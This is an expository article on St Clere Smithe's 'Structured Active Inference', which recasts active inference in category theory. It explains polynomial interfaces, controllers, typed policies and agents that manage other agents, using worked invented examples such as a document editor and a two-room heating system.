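# Structured Active Inference: Toby St Clere Smithe's typed interfaces for agents

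## What the paper proposes and the mathematics it starts from

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of neuroscience. It describes an agent, such as an animal or a robot, as a system with a probabilistic model of its surroundings. The agent updates the model as it receives observations, and acts to bring about the observations it expects or prefers. Structured active inference is a proposal to rewrite the theory in category theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with how things compose. Toby St Clere Smithe, then at VERSES Research Lab, announced it in June 2024 in a short paper with long appendices.

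In *Structured Active Inference*, St Clere Smithe (2024) asks how active inference should describe an agent getting on a bicycle or setting off in a car. Someone on foot can walk, turn round and pick things up. On a bicycle, the same person can pedal and brake, and feels the road through the handlebars. Both the available actions and the incoming sensations have changed. According to St Clere Smithe, current presentations of active inference give no "canonical answer" here, and more generally no clear way to describe an agent that can change its interface. An interface here is a formal description of what a system can put out and take in.

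### Active inference with a fixed boundary

Active inference rests on the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed first as an account of responses in the cortex and then as a theory of the whole brain. Maxwell Ramstead, who works on the principle and has published with Friston, wrote in the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) that it has been "quite polarizing" and has in some respects yet to live up to the hype. In *Structured Active Inference*, St Clere Smithe accepts the theory without entering the dispute over it, and changes its mathematical form.

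The agent's generative model is its model of the world. It contains hidden states (where the bicycle is, how fast it is moving), a rule for how those states change under the agent's actions, and a rule for which observations each state produces. The generative process is the real environment outside the agent, which produces the observations and receives the actions. The model can differ from the process, as when a cyclist's model predicts a dry road but the real one has ice on it.

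Perception is belief updating. The agent starts with a probability distribution over hidden states, receives an observation o, and revises the distribution. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, but computing it is usually too expensive, so the agent settles for an approximate distribution q and improves it by lowering a quantity called free energy. St. Clere Smithe (2022), in *Polynomial Life*, states an equality for this quantity, which in simpler notation reads

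F = D(q(s), p(s | o)) − log p(o),

where s stands for the hidden states and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The second term does not depend on q, so lowering F by adjusting q can only bring q closer to the exact answer.

The agent needs a different quantity for choosing actions, because it has to choose before the resulting observation arrives. For each course of action, it predicts the observations that would follow and computes an expected free energy. In its common form, this is low when the predicted observations match the preferred ones, and lower still when the agent expects to learn something from them. A cyclist unsure of the route, for example, might stop to look at a map solely to learn the way.

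In the talk *Compositional Active Inference*, St Clere Smithe (2021) used the example of homeostasis, which means keeping an important quantity within acceptable bounds. Suppose a system can sense the temperature around it and move about, and has a high-precision prior belief that the temperature is in an acceptable range. If the system minimises free energy, it will tend to move to places where the temperature is in that range, so the belief plays the role that a goal would play in other theories.

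A system and its surroundings influence each other only through a boundary, a set of variables that the active inference literature calls a Markov blanket. Modellers usually describe the system and its surroundings as a partially observable Markov decision problem, or POMDP. They list the hidden states, the observations and the actions, then give the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action. These sets stay fixed, and every action counts as valid in every state. St Clere Smithe thinks this approach suits little beyond individual agents with unchanging Markov blankets in static environments.

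A modeller can get round the restriction for the bicycle by giving the agent every action it will ever need and stipulating that pedalling does nothing for a person standing on the pavement. Textbooks on fully observed decision problems often let the list of actions depend on the state instead. That is awkward when the state is hidden, since an agent unsure of its state could be unsure which actions it has. So the case against POMDPs seems to be more about generality than impossibility. Listing every action in advance works for one rider and one bicycle that somebody foresaw, but it gives no rule for adding a vehicle or for joining several such agents into a larger system. Joining agents matters most to St Clere Smithe, who argues that realistic models of many agents will be too complex to handle without a framework for composing them.

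### Wiring one system into another

The framework comes from categorical systems theory, which treats interfaces as objects in their own right and studies the maps between them. Its simplest interface is a pair of sets (O, I), with O the possible outputs of a system and I its possible inputs. A map from one such interface to another is a lens, and it says how to put an inner system inside an outer one. A lens from (O, I) to (P, J) consists of two functions:

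- out: O → P, which turns each inner output into an outer output;
- in: O × J → I, which takes the current inner output and an outer input and returns an inner input.

In a heated room, for example, the inner system outputs a temperature reading and takes in a command, "on" or "off", for the heater. The outer system, which the occupant uses, shows "cold", "comfortable" or "hot" and accepts a target temperature. The function *out* converts the reading into one of the three words. The function *in* compares the reading with the target and returns "on" or "off". Because *in* uses the reading, there is feedback from the inner system's output to its next input.

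The lens specifies only the wiring, not the room or the heater, so any system with the right inner interface can go inside it. St Clere Smithe illustrates this with Moore machines, which are simple automata. Each has a set of states S, a function S → O that gives the output in each state, and a function S × I → S that gives the next state for each input. To rewire a Moore machine along a lens, one keeps its states, passes its output through *out*, and translates each outer input through *in* before running the old update. Lenses also chain, so a lens from the room to the flat followed by one from the flat to the building gives a lens from the room to the building.

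A lens still has the POMDP's limitation, because the pair (O, I) fixes one set of inputs regardless of what the system is currently doing.

### Polynomials and the closed eye

Polynomials remove that limitation. In school algebra y^4 + y is a recipe for turning one number into another. Here it describes an interface. Each term stands for a configuration, and the exponent of the term lists the inputs that the system can receive in that configuration. In general one writes

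p = Σ y^p[i], with one term for each configuration i,

where p[i] is the set of inputs allowed in configuration i. Niu and Spivak (2023), in *Polynomial Functors*, the textbook to which the paper refers its readers, call the configurations "positions" and the inputs "directions". The set of configurations goes by the name p(1), because substituting 1 for y turns every term into 1 and so counts the terms.

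In a footnote, St Clere Smithe gives the example that closing one's eyes changes the sense data one receives. The footnote has no numbers, so suppose for illustration that an open eye can receive any of four images and a closed eye receives only darkness. The eye's interface is then y^4 + y, with four possible inputs when open and one when closed. A fixed interface with the same two configurations would be 2y^4, which allows four inputs in both. The first interface has five possible pairs of configuration and input, and the second has eight. The three extra pairs describe a closed eye that receives different images, and anyone who builds the model on 2y^4 must specify what happens in each.

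The term y gives the closed eye one possible input, which lets the system keep running while the eye is shut. An exponent of zero would mean that the eye could receive nothing, not even darkness or the passing of a moment, and a system of this kind has no next step without a possible input.

The word "functor" in "polynomial functor" means that y can be replaced by a set as well as a number. If the eye has three internal states, substituting 3 for y in y^4 + y gives 3^4 + 3 = 84 possibilities. Each is a complete instruction for one moment, specifying whether the lid is open and which internal state comes next for each signal that could arrive. With 2y^4, the count rises to 162. Most of the increase consists of instructions for how a closed eye should respond to images it cannot see.

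Maps between polynomials work like lenses, except that the inward function may differ from one configuration to the next. A map from p to q sends each configuration i of p to a configuration of q and then, for that i, sends each input allowed by q back to an input allowed by p. For example, one can wire the eye, y^4 + y, into an outer system with interface 2y^4, such as a screen that always shows one of four images. When the lid is open, the image passes through unchanged. When it is closed, all four images become darkness. Wiring in the other direction, with open matched to open and closed to closed, would require choosing an image for the closed eye to see. Every ordinary lens interface (O, I) corresponds to the monomial Oy^I, in which all configurations allow the same inputs. The polynomial framework therefore contains the old one and adds mode-dependence, where the allowed inputs vary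 with the current configuration.

To wire several systems together one first has to place them side by side, and for this St Clere Smithe uses the parallel product, written ⊗. It pairs every configuration of p with every configuration of q, and multiplies the sets of inputs:

p ⊗ q = Σ y^(p[i] × q[j]), with one term for each pair (i, j).

For two eyes that open and close separately,

(y^4 + y) ⊗ (y^4 + y) = y^16 + 2y^4 + y.

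There are sixteen possible pairs of images with both eyes open, four with one open, and one with both shut. Ordinary multiplication of polynomials adds exponents and would give y^8 + 2y^5 + y^2, which describes a system that receives a signal through exactly one eye at each moment. The interface y has one configuration and one input, and placing it beside another interface changes nothing. It belongs to a closed system, which runs by itself without taking in or giving out any information.

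Two systems side by side always form a system on the product interface, but not every system on that interface splits into two independent ones. For example, if an image in the left eye makes the right lid close, the pair still has the interface y^16 + 2y^4 + y, but the eyes are not independent.

A map out of the product connects systems that have been placed side by side. St Clere Smithe gave a small example in the 2021 talk. The first system outputs b and z and takes in u and c, while the second outputs c and takes in z. The outward function keeps b and hides the rest. The inward function receives u from outside, passes u and c to the first system, and passes z to the second. The result is a single system that outputs b and takes in u, with an internal loop hidden from outside.

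### Which way round the interface goes

A polynomial's configurations list what a system puts out, and its exponents list what the system then accepts. In the eye example, the polynomial describes a body, so the configurations are bodily states and the exponents are sense signals. For a generative model, the roles are reversed. The configurations are the observations the model predicts, and the exponents are the actions available when it predicts them. The agent's control system supplies these actions.

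Read this way, a polynomial can describe the cyclist. Suppose the model predicts one of two observations, "beside the bicycle" or "on the bicycle". The first allows the actions walk and mount, and the second allows pedal, brake, steer and dismount, so the interface is y^2 + y^4. The numbers are again only an illustration, since the paper doesn't work through the bicycle example. The available actions now depend on the model's output, which avoids the awkwardness of tying them to a hidden state.

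But someone had to write both terms down beforehand. A polynomial describes switching only between modes already on the list, so an agent that meets an unfamiliar vehicle would need a different polynomial. St Clere Smithe's answer to the opening question therefore depends on a further construction, in which an agent's actions are changes to its own structure. Spivak (2026) works on the same problem in *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties*. Spivak notes that an earlier theory of systems with evolving wiring keeps each system's interface fixed, and introduces "polynomial trees" for cases such as a cell that gains or loses receptors as it differentiates.

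### Earlier versions, and the paper that was to follow

Most of these ingredients predate 2024. David Spivak, a mathematician at the Topos Institute in Berkeley, listed the opening and closing of eyes as one of the motivating examples in the talk notes *Mode dependent dynamical systems and polynomial functors* (2020). St Clere Smithe, then a doctoral student in Oxford, used polynomials as interfaces in the 2021 talk and called each one a "phenotype". The talk ended with open questions, including whether logic could encode constraints on how active systems behave.

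The first part of *Compositional Active Inference*, from 2021, set out "statistical games", which pair a process of inference with a measure of how well it performs in a given context. *Compositional Active Inference II* (St. Clere Smithe, 2022) added dynamics, so that a system could play such a game over time. It gave polynomials "a formal role akin to" that of the Markov blanket, and used the example of an eye that perceives only when its lid is open. It dealt with inference inside a single system and left interacting agents to later parts. *Polynomial Life* had already sketched the wider picture, in which a system acts by changing shape, as a hedgehog does when it rolls into a ball to shield its belly. In these papers the configurations are bodily shapes, so the eye example fits awkwardly with the generative models of the 2024 paper.

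The Oxford thesis, *Mathematical foundations for a compositional account of the Bayesian brain*, collected much of this work in 2022 as "first steps" towards a compositional account of active inference. By the end of that year St Clere Smithe was at VERSES and had co-written *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* with Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022). The 2024 paper combines interfaces, models and control systems in one definition of an agent. It also expresses hopes for safety that the earlier mathematical work had only touched on.

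St Clere Smithe labels the paper an extended abstract and "an announcement of work in progress", with appendices that "sketch the key structures". It reports no experiment and comes with no software. In the notes for an online session with St Clere Smithe in August 2024, also headed *Structured Active Inference* (2024), one reader complains that "no particular example drives this". The complaint is largely fair. The appendices contain examples, but they show what the definitions permit, and none is a model of a particular agent in a particular environment.

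Smithe wrote in the paper that a full exposition would "follow soon", but none appears to have come out. The page *Toby St Clere Smithe* on the bibliography site csauthors.net, which covers papers up to 2025, lists only the extended abstract under this title. It also lists a newer paper, from March 2025, on variational inference.

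## An agent that operates a computer interface

At any moment, a computer program shows something and accepts certain commands, which can depend on what it is showing. St Clere Smithe proposes encoding such an interface as a polynomial and giving an artificial agent an interface derived from it. The appendices define the agent's parts but don't assemble them into an agent for a particular program, so this section uses an invented program as its example.

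Suppose the program handles one document. While the document is closed, the agent can wait or open it. Once it is open, the agent can read, write or close it. The agent observes either "closed", which allows two actions, or "opened", which allows three, so the interface is p = y^2 + y^3. If another user has locked the document, the command to open it does nothing, and the display doesn't reveal the lock.

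### The model

A generative model over p consists of a set S of hidden states, an output map from S to the observations, and an update. The update gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and each action that p allows in that state.

The document needs three hidden states: *free* (closed, with no lock), *locked* (closed, with a lock) and *opened*. The output map sends both *free* and *locked* to the observation "closed". Opening changes *free* to *opened* but has no effect on *locked*. Closing changes *opened* back to *free*, and the remaining actions leave the state unchanged. The modeller therefore has to specify 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 cases, compared with 15 in a POMDP with the same states and all five actions in every state.

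The output map must be an ordinary function, whereas a classical generative model usually gives only a probability for each observation. St Clere Smithe explains that the allowed actions depend on the observation, so a state with no definite observation has no definite set of actions. The solution is to store the current observation as part of the state and let the update draw the next one at random. In the printed formula, the new observation depends on the old hidden state, so it lags one step behind. To keep it current, a modeller would have to draw it from the new hidden state.

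### The controller

The model can't run by itself, because it needs an action at every step. The controller supplies one, and its interface is [p, y], which St Clere Smithe calls the dual of p. In general [p, q] is an interface whose configurations are the possible wirings from p into q. When q is the closed interface y, a wiring amounts to choosing one allowed action for every possible observation. The formula then simplifies to

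[p, y] = (Π p[i]) y^p(1),

where Π multiplies together the sets of allowed actions. Each configuration of the controller is a complete rule, and the exponent means that the controller then takes in an observation.

For the document, [p, y] = 6y^2, where 6 is the number of possible rules. One of them is "open if closed, read if opened". If the interface allowed all five commands in both states, it would be 2y^5, and there would be 5 × 5 = 25 rules. The additional 19 rules each contain at least one impossible instruction, such as "write if closed".

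*Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* (2026) applies a similar idea to programs, treating a polynomial as the interface of a function whose result type depends on its argument. A controller's rule is such a function, since it must return one of two commands for "closed" and one of three for "opened". In a language with dependent types, the compiler rejects a rule containing "write if closed" before the program runs.

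When the model and the controller run together, the model outputs an observation, and the controller's current rule turns it into an action. The model then receives the action, while the controller receives the observation. The pair takes no outside input, so the agent can use it to "unroll" the model, predicting what would happen over several steps.

Despite the word "dual", one can't recover the model's interface from the controller's. The interface y + y^6, with one action in the first configuration and six in the second, also has the dual 6y^2. Taking the dual of 6y^2 gives 64y^6, which is neither of the original interfaces.

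Suppose the program can crash and then accepts no commands. The interface becomes y^2 + y^3 + 1, and the product in the formula becomes 2 × 3 × 0 = 0, so there are no rules. No controller then exists for any model on this interface that has at least one state, even if the model never reaches the crash. The modeller can fix this by giving the crashed program one dummy action, "wait", just as the closed eye needed one possible input.

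### What counts as an agent

In Definition A1, an agent has an interface p, a set of hidden states S, a generative model over p that uses those states, and a controller. The controller is a Moore machine over [p, y] whose states are the probability distributions on S, which are the agent's possible beliefs. St Clere Smithe calls the controller's output map the policy and says that its update map performs inference.

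To justify the definition, St Clere Smithe checks it on the classical interface Oy^A, where the same set A of actions is available after every observation in O. The dual is A^O y^O, so the controller needs a map from beliefs to functions O → A, and a second map that takes a belief and an observation to a new belief. Writing D(S) for the set of distributions on S, one can rearrange these as

- action selection: D(S) × O → A;
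- belief updating: D(S) × O → D(S).

These are the two jobs of a classical active inference agent. With a polynomial interface, the second map keeps its form, but the first must return an action allowed by the observation it receives.

In the document example, the agent might start 80% confident that the document is free and 20% confident that someone has locked it. It adopts the rule "open if closed, read if opened", sees "closed", and issues the command to open. Its model now predicts *opened* with probability 0.8 and *locked* with probability 0.2. Before it sees the result, it adopts another rule, "wait if closed, write if opened". If the display still shows "closed", the agent waits and, by Bayes' rule, becomes certain that the document is locked. The controller can work out the action from its old belief and the observation, although it never receives the action as a separate input.

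That is one sensible way to fill in the two maps, but much worse ones also satisfy Definition A1. For example, an agent that never revises its beliefs and always follows "wait if closed, close if opened" satisfies it, whatever its model predicts. The text around the definition describes a controller that minimises expected free energy, but the definition itself fixes only what each map takes and returns, and doesn't include preferences over outcomes. St. Clere Smithe's earlier *Polynomial Life* had a stricter standard, at least for perception, because the best responses in its games coincide with optimal inferences. The 2024 definition doesn't include that standard.

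The definition also omits the real program. The controller can attach to any system with interface p, including the program if p describes it correctly. If a new release of the software no longer allows writing to old documents, "write" is still valid on p but fails in the program.

### A polynomial account that starts from beliefs

Researchers at the Topos Institute approached active inference through the aspect that Definition A1 leaves open. In September 2024, Spivak and Sophie Libkind organised a workshop in Berkeley to bring category theorists and active inference researchers together, and St Clere Smithe took part (Topos Institute, *ACT2Infer*, 2024). A month later, Libkind's *Two takeaways from ACT2Infer* (2024) named "a polynomial functor account of active inference" as the main conceptual takeaway.

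*A polynomial account of Bayesian update* (Topos Institute, 2024), published before the workshop, had already provided the belief-updating half of such an account. It uses the example of a coin that is either fair or always lands heads. A learner who gives the all-heads coin a probability of 0.1 raises this to 0.18 after seeing heads, and drops it to zero after seeing tails. A learner who starts out certain of the all-heads coin cannot update after seeing tails, because Bayes' rule would divide by zero. The construction handles this with an explicit error, so the system either updates or stops on each piece of data.

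The learner's interface is y^D with y + 1 substituted for y, where D is the set of possible data. For a coin this gives

(y + 1)^2 = y^2 + 2y + 1.

An open-minded learner is in the configuration y^2 and can process either result. A learner who is certain that the coin always lands heads is in one of the two y configurations, where only heads is possible. So the learner's interface is mode-dependent, and the learner's beliefs determine the mode.

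By contrast, St Clere Smithe's controller always has a monomial interface (6y^2 for the document), so it must accept every observation, whatever it believes. Suppose the document agent is certain that the document is locked, and under its model locks never lift. It tries "open" again, but the other user has meanwhile released the lock, and the display shows "opened". The agent gave this observation probability zero, so Bayes' rule gives no new belief, but the update map must still return one. Exact Bayesian updating is optional under Definition A1, and by itself it sometimes fails to define a controller, so the modeller must decide what the agent should believe after an observation it considered impossible.

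The Topos account is more careful about inference but covers action in less detail. At the end, it suggests, but doesn't carry out, replacing the coin's likelihoods with models of action, sensation and changing hypotheses, and finding a suitable conditioning map.

### The calculator

St Clere Smithe's own example of a computer interface is a calculator language with addition, multiplication, negation and a constant for each real number:

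p = {+, ×}y^2 + {−}y + ℝ.

Here the polynomial describes a grammar. Each term is an operation, and its exponent is the number of arguments, which is two for a sum, one for a negation and none for a constant. Replacing y with a set X of inputs gives all the expressions with one operation. If X contains just 2 and 3, p(X) contains four sums, four products, two negations and the constants.

This p can't serve as the agent's interface, because the constants have exponent zero and would leave the controller with no rules. St Clere Smithe instead derives the interface ℝy^p(X) for a machine that takes an expression and returns a real number. An agent using the machine observes the last answer and acts by entering the next expression. The agent can enter any expression after any answer, so the interface is, as St Clere Smithe notes, "in the end, monomial". Its inputs have a rich internal structure,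 but it is still the fixed kind of interface that lenses already covered.

For a language with several types of output, St Clere Smithe suggests a family of grammars p_j, with outputs O_j and inputs X_j, and the interface Σ O_j y^(p_j(X_j)). The sum makes the allowed expressions depend on the last output. Read literally, however, it also seems to keep the machine in one type, because after an output of type j the machine accepts only expressions from p_j, whose values again have type j. An interface for a spreadsheet that moves between numbers and text, for example, would need a different arrangement, and the paper doesn't give one.

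### Typed policies

In classical active inference, a policy is a sequence of actions, and any sequence is valid because every action is valid. St Clere Smithe writes that policies in the structured version are typed, meaning each action has to be available where the previous one leads. Definition A1 uses "policy" differently, to mean the controller's map from beliefs and observations to actions, and this difference affects what one can check.

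If we ignore the lock, so that opening always works, there are 2 valid sequences of one action from "closed", 5 of two and 13 of three, compared with 125 untyped sequences of three. For ten actions, there are 10,946 valid sequences and 9,765,625 untyped ones. An agent that plans by comparing sequences therefore has much less to search, and a checker can reject "write, open, close" without running it. To do so, the checker needs information about where each action leads, which comes from the model, not the polynomial.

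With the lock back, opening may fail. The sequence "open, write, close" now becomes invalid at its second step with probability 0.2, because the document may still be closed. No action is available both when the document is closed and when it is open, so no sequence that is sure to remain valid can continue after "open". Only two of the thirteen sequences meet that condition: waiting three times, and waiting twice before trying to open. All six rules remain valid. For example, "open if closed, write if opened" gives a valid action whatever the display shows. When outcomes are uncertain, the name "typed policy" therefore fits the controller's map better than the sequence.

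St Clere Smithe offers a stronger version for interfaces that come from a category. The configurations are the objects of the category, the actions at an object are the arrows leaving it, and a policy is a chain of arrows, each starting where the last one ended. Every object in a category has an arrow to itself, which removes the problem of configurations without actions. But each arrow has one fixed destination, so a single arrow can't represent an attempt to open a document that may be locked. St Clere Smithe suggests in a footnote that weighting the arrows could represent chance, but doesn't make clear which arrows the agent would choose and which would be up to the environment.

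St Clere Smithe counts typed policies as a step towards safer agents, partly because they can be type-checked. Type-checking gives only a limited assurance of safety, though. The sequence "open, write, close" passes the check even if the agent overwrites the only copy of someone's thesis, and ruling that out takes a separate statement of what the agent must not do. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which tests language-model agents on software tools, treats safety separately in its definition of a task. One condition describes the state the user asked for, and another covers whether the agent's whole series of steps was safe. The paper also lists faults that can affect a correctly formed call, such as a program carrying out a command and then losing the reply. If the agent sends the command again, it may write the same paragraph twice, even though both calls are well typed.

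A language model produces text rather than typed actions. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a language model receives a summary of the current belief and must name an action from a menu on a single line. If the output doesn't match the format exactly, the system prompts the model once more. After a second failure, it takes a default action set for that domain, such as listening at the door in a standard puzzle about a hidden tiger. The system therefore handles invalid output at run time, while a typed controller would exclude it in advance. One default per domain wouldn't work for the document, because no action is valid in both configurations. The designer would need one default for "closed" and another for "opened", and such a pair is again one of the six rules.

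### Do the examples justify the construction?

Andrius, the reader who complained in the notes for St Clere Smithe's online session that no example drives the paper, liked how a polynomial lists several contexts together. But Andrius compared the paper as a whole to buying things for a new home without having seen it, with a reason for every item in the cart, and expected a few helpful ideas from it but little connection to a real-life model.

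The paper's example of a computer interface is a weak answer to the objection, because the calculator doesn't need the new mathematics. The document does need an interface that varies, and the construction handles it correctly, but so would a table of permitted commands for each display. To justify using polynomials for software, the paper would need a larger example, in which programmers join many interfaces and want the rules for the whole to follow from the rules for the parts. It offers none, so the objection stands, although it concerns the motivation for the definitions and doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

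Later work applies polynomials to practical agents but doesn't use St Clere Smithe's definition. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) describes a language-model agent's interface as a sum with one term for each action or message. Each term's exponent lists the observations that can come back. This reverses the roles in St Clere Smithe's generative model. In the document example, Banu's version would record that "open" can return "opened" or "closed". It wouldn't stop the agent from choosing "write" while the document is closed, because the agent's internal state alone determines its action.

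Banu's system does most of its checking on the wires between agents. Each wire has one of seven types, including text, JSON (a standard format for structured data), tool call and approval, and a connection is valid only if the types at both ends match. Connecting an agent that produces prose to one that requires JSON therefore causes an error before the system starts. But a command to write and a command to open are both tool calls, so the types don't distinguish valid commands from invalid ones. For a model's raw output, Banu adds a validator that tries to parse the text and sends any error back to the model for another attempt.

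Banu's paper comes with more working software than structured active inference has, including 1,813 tests and 116 examples. It also states that the wiring rules determine only which arrangements are well formed, and that claims about the agents' behavior need further assumptions about what is inside them.

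## Agents that manage other agents or change their own structure

In an ordinary wiring diagram, a designer decides which part feeds which, and the connections stay fixed. Shapiro and Spivak (2022), in *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories*, point out that connections between real things often change, and they develop the mathematics of systems that rewire themselves according to what flows through them. St Clere Smithe uses closely related mathematics for agents that connect other agents.

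### Wiring that changes as the system runs

The controller of a single agent has the interface [p, y], which wires p into a closed system. For any two interfaces,

[q, p] = Σ y^F(φ), with one term for each wiring φ of q into p,

where F(φ) is the set of pairs (i, x) of a configuration i of q and an input x that p then allows. Shapiro and Spivak describe a system on this interface as a machine that outputs wirings and takes in what flows through them. Its state fixes the current wiring, and whatever passes through helps to determine the next state.

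Structured Active Inference uses a prediction market as one example. Members submit probabilities, and the market averages them, giving more weight to members with better reputations. The market is a machine whose state is the members' reputations and whose wiring is the weighted average. Once the outcome is known, the reputations change, and so do the weights in the next average.

In the ordinary category of polynomials, an arrow from q to p is one fixed wiring. "Animating" the category replaces each arrow with a system on [q, p], which St Clere Smithe (2023) describes as a system that "emits morphisms". To compose a system from q to p with one from p to r, one runs them side by side and joins their current wirings at p, which is then hidden inside the composite system. A fixed wiring is the special case of a system with one state. When the systems are generative models, St Clere Smithe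 calls the result "generative Poly".

An agent also needs a controller, and Definition B1 adds it. The definition describes a bicategory called **Agent**, meaning a category that also has arrows between its arrows and whose composition laws hold only up to a suitable equivalence. Its objects are polynomials. An arrow from q to p consists of

- a generative model over [q, p] with a set S of hidden states;
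- a controller over [p, q] whose states are the probability distributions on S.

If q is the closed interface y, then [y, p] is just p, and the arrow is an agent in the sense of Definition A1. If q is a product such as q₁ ⊗ q₂, the arrow is a manager that combines two lower-level agents into one agent with interface p.

### A manager for two rooms

St Clere Smithe describes the manager of two agents using letters for all the sets, so the heating system here is an invented example. The bedroom agent observes "cold" or "warm" and sets its radiator to "on" or "off". The living-room agent does the same. The flat observes "comfortable" or "uncomfortable" and sets the boiler to "run" or "idle". The manager's model has two hidden states, *day* and *night*. During the day, the flat counts as uncomfortable if either room is cold, and at night only if the bedroom is cold.

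Suppose the bedroom's model predicts "warm" and the living room's predicts "cold". In the state *day*, the manager's model combines these into "uncomfortable". If the boiler runs, the manager's model sends "off" to the bedroom's model and "on" to the living room's, and each room's model computes its next state. In the state *night*, the wiring changes and the same two predictions give "comfortable", whereas a fixed lens would give the same result in both states.

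The controllers work in the opposite direction. The manager receives the observation "uncomfortable" from outside and generates an observation for each room, perhaps "warm" for the bedroom and "cold" for the living room. The room agents update their beliefs and choose "off" and "on". The manager receives both choices, sets the boiler to "run", and updates its own belief about whether it is day or night.

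| | Passes up to the manager | Passes down to the rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Models | predicted room observations | radiator settings implied by the boiler's action |
| Controllers | radiator settings the room agents choose | room observations the manager generates |

The manager's controller influences the room agents through what they observe, then determines how their choices affect the boiler. It never orders a radiator to turn on. The room agents receive their own thermometer readings only if the designer includes those readings in the flat's outer observation.

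The definition also doesn't require the two halves to agree. The bedroom's model may predict "cold" while the manager generates "warm" for the bedroom agent. The radiator setting the agent chooses may also differ from the one that updates its model. A sensible manager would avoid such mismatches, but Definition B1, like Definition A1, specifies only what each map takes and returns.

From outside, the flat has the same interface as a single room, with two observations and two actions. This interface hides the individual temperatures and radiator settings, so a manager for the whole building could treat the flat as one room. St Clere Smithe writes that all of this structure follows from the rules, is "in principle" fully automatable, and extends to any number of levels.

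Even a flat with two rooms has many possible wirings. There are 2^4 = 16 ways to turn two room observations into one for the flat, and 4^8 = 65,536 ways to turn two room observations and a boiler action into two radiator settings. Multiplying these gives 1,048,576 wirings, compared with 64 for one room and about 7 × 10^16 for three. Running the manager is easy because its model uses only one wiring for *day* and one for *night*. Finding two good wirings among a million is harder, and the definition doesn't help with that.

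All the interfaces in this example are monomials, as in the paper's version. The construction allows each room's available actions to depend on its observation, but the paper doesn't work out such a case.

### Deep active inference

Many active inference models have one agent with several levels, where the output of each level controls the level below. St Clere Smithe presents these "deep" models as a special case of **Agent**, a chain of arrows

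y → y^A₁ → y^A₂ → …

in which higher numbers stand for higher levels. Each interface has a single configuration, so a level passes only actions to its neighbour. The paper leaves it to the reader "to write out the details and check the correspondence".

The downward half is easy to check, since a model from y^A₁ to y^A₂ turns its state and an action at the second level into an action at the first, as a deep model should. The upward half is less clear because, with only one configuration, the lowest controller receives the same input at every step and has no evidence for updating its beliefs. St Clere Smithe mentions that levels may also predict other observations, but treats these as "effectively extraneous" because they don't affect how the model evolves. But they do matter for perception, so anyone completing the proof would have to include them.

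### Composing the inference

A manager and its rooms each have their own inference process, and joining these processes may not produce a good one. For models arranged in a sequence, St Clere Smithe (2020) proved in *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* that inverting the parts and composing the results gives exactly the same belief update as inverting the whole. Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe (2023) studied this rule in a more general setting in *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference*.

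Suppose a boiler has failed with probability 0.2. A failed boiler always leaves the room cold, and a working one leaves it cold a quarter of the time. A thermometer shows "cold" with probability 0.9 in a cold room and 0.1 in a warm one. It now shows "cold", and the occupant wants to know whether the boiler has failed.

Carrying the prior forward gives a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 that the room is cold. Bayes' rule for the thermometer alone raises this to 0.36/0.42 = 6/7. Bayes' rule for the boiler alone gives a probability of 1/2 that the boiler has failed if the room is cold, and zero if the room is warm. Combining the two gives 6/7 × 1/2 = 3/7, the same result as treating boiler and thermometer as one model. In general, for a process c followed by a process d, one inverts d using the prior that c predicts, then inverts c using the original prior.

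St Clere Smithe and Perin (2025), in *AutoBayes*, extend this Bayesian chain rule to approximate inference. Each part of a model comes with its own local inversion, which may be exact or approximate, and its own loss function. They split the loss into an energy, which measures how poorly the model fits, and an entropy, which measures how spread out the inferred beliefs are. Energies simply add. Entropies combine by a rule like the one for inference, and the free energy of the whole becomes

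F(π, z) = F_d(c∗π, z) + the average of F_c(π, y),

where π is the prior, z the final observation, c∗π the prior carried forward through c, and y the intermediate variable, averaged over what d's inversion infers from z. A modeller can therefore assemble the loss for a complicated model from its parts instead of deriving it by hand. Smithe and Perin compare this to automatic differentiation, the method by which deep-learning software assembles gradients.

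Training the parts still takes some care, because changing the parameters of c alters the prior that reaches d, and changing d alters the values of y on which c is evaluated. Combining the gradients of the parts in the obvious way therefore doesn't always give the gradient of the whole, and software would have to account for the difference. Smithe and Perin leave the implementation to future work.

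*AutoBayes* covers inference and learning but not action. Its examples include mixture models, supervised learning and Bayesian deep learning, and it has no policies or expected free energy. It therefore fills in part of the perceptual half of Definition B1 but doesn't add to its account of how actions are chosen. Category theory can also handle planning, as in *Active Inference in String Diagrams* (2023), which uses diagrams of boxes and wires to describe both perception and planning.

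A further difficulty with placing parts side by side is that separate beliefs about them leave out how they depend on each other. Suppose both rooms are cold if the boiler fails and warm if it works, and the boiler has a 20% chance of failing. Then there is a 20% chance that both rooms are cold and no chance that only one is. Two separate beliefs record only a 20% chance of cold for each room. Multiplying them gives a 4% chance that both are cold and a 32% chance that exactly one is. If the bedroom turns out to be cold, a joint belief makes it certain that the living room is cold too, while the separate belief about the living room stays at 20%. Smithe and Perin note this loss for parallel inversions in general, and show that for the usual entropy its size is the mutual information, a measure of dependence between variables.

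Definition B1 has the same problem. An agent composed from parts with hidden states S and T has hidden states S × T, so its controller should hold joint beliefs about both. Composing the two controllers gives only separate beliefs about S and T, so strictly the composite doesn't meet the definition. Splitting the joint belief into separate ones, updating each and multiplying them back together repairs this, but discards any correlation between the rooms. The manager can restore some of it, for example by inferring a boiler failure from the bedroom's radiator setting and generating "cold" for the living room, but somebody has to design that behaviour because composition alone doesn't provide it.

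The definition also gives no conditions under which a collection of agents that each minimise free energy will behave like a single agent that minimises it. *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (2026) derives such conditions for networks of machines and their digital models, where the collective acts as a single active inference agent at each level. The collective behaviour in these networks comes from machines exchanging beliefs over a wireless network, without top-down coordination.

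### Shared goals without a manager

A few months before *Structured Active Inference*, St Clere Smithe co-wrote a paper about groups of equals, *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the philosopher Edmund Husserl's account of how people experience time. A "protention" is the implicit anticipation of what is about to happen, as when a listener expects the next note of a tune. According to the paper, people share a goal when they share such anticipations, including anticipations of one another.

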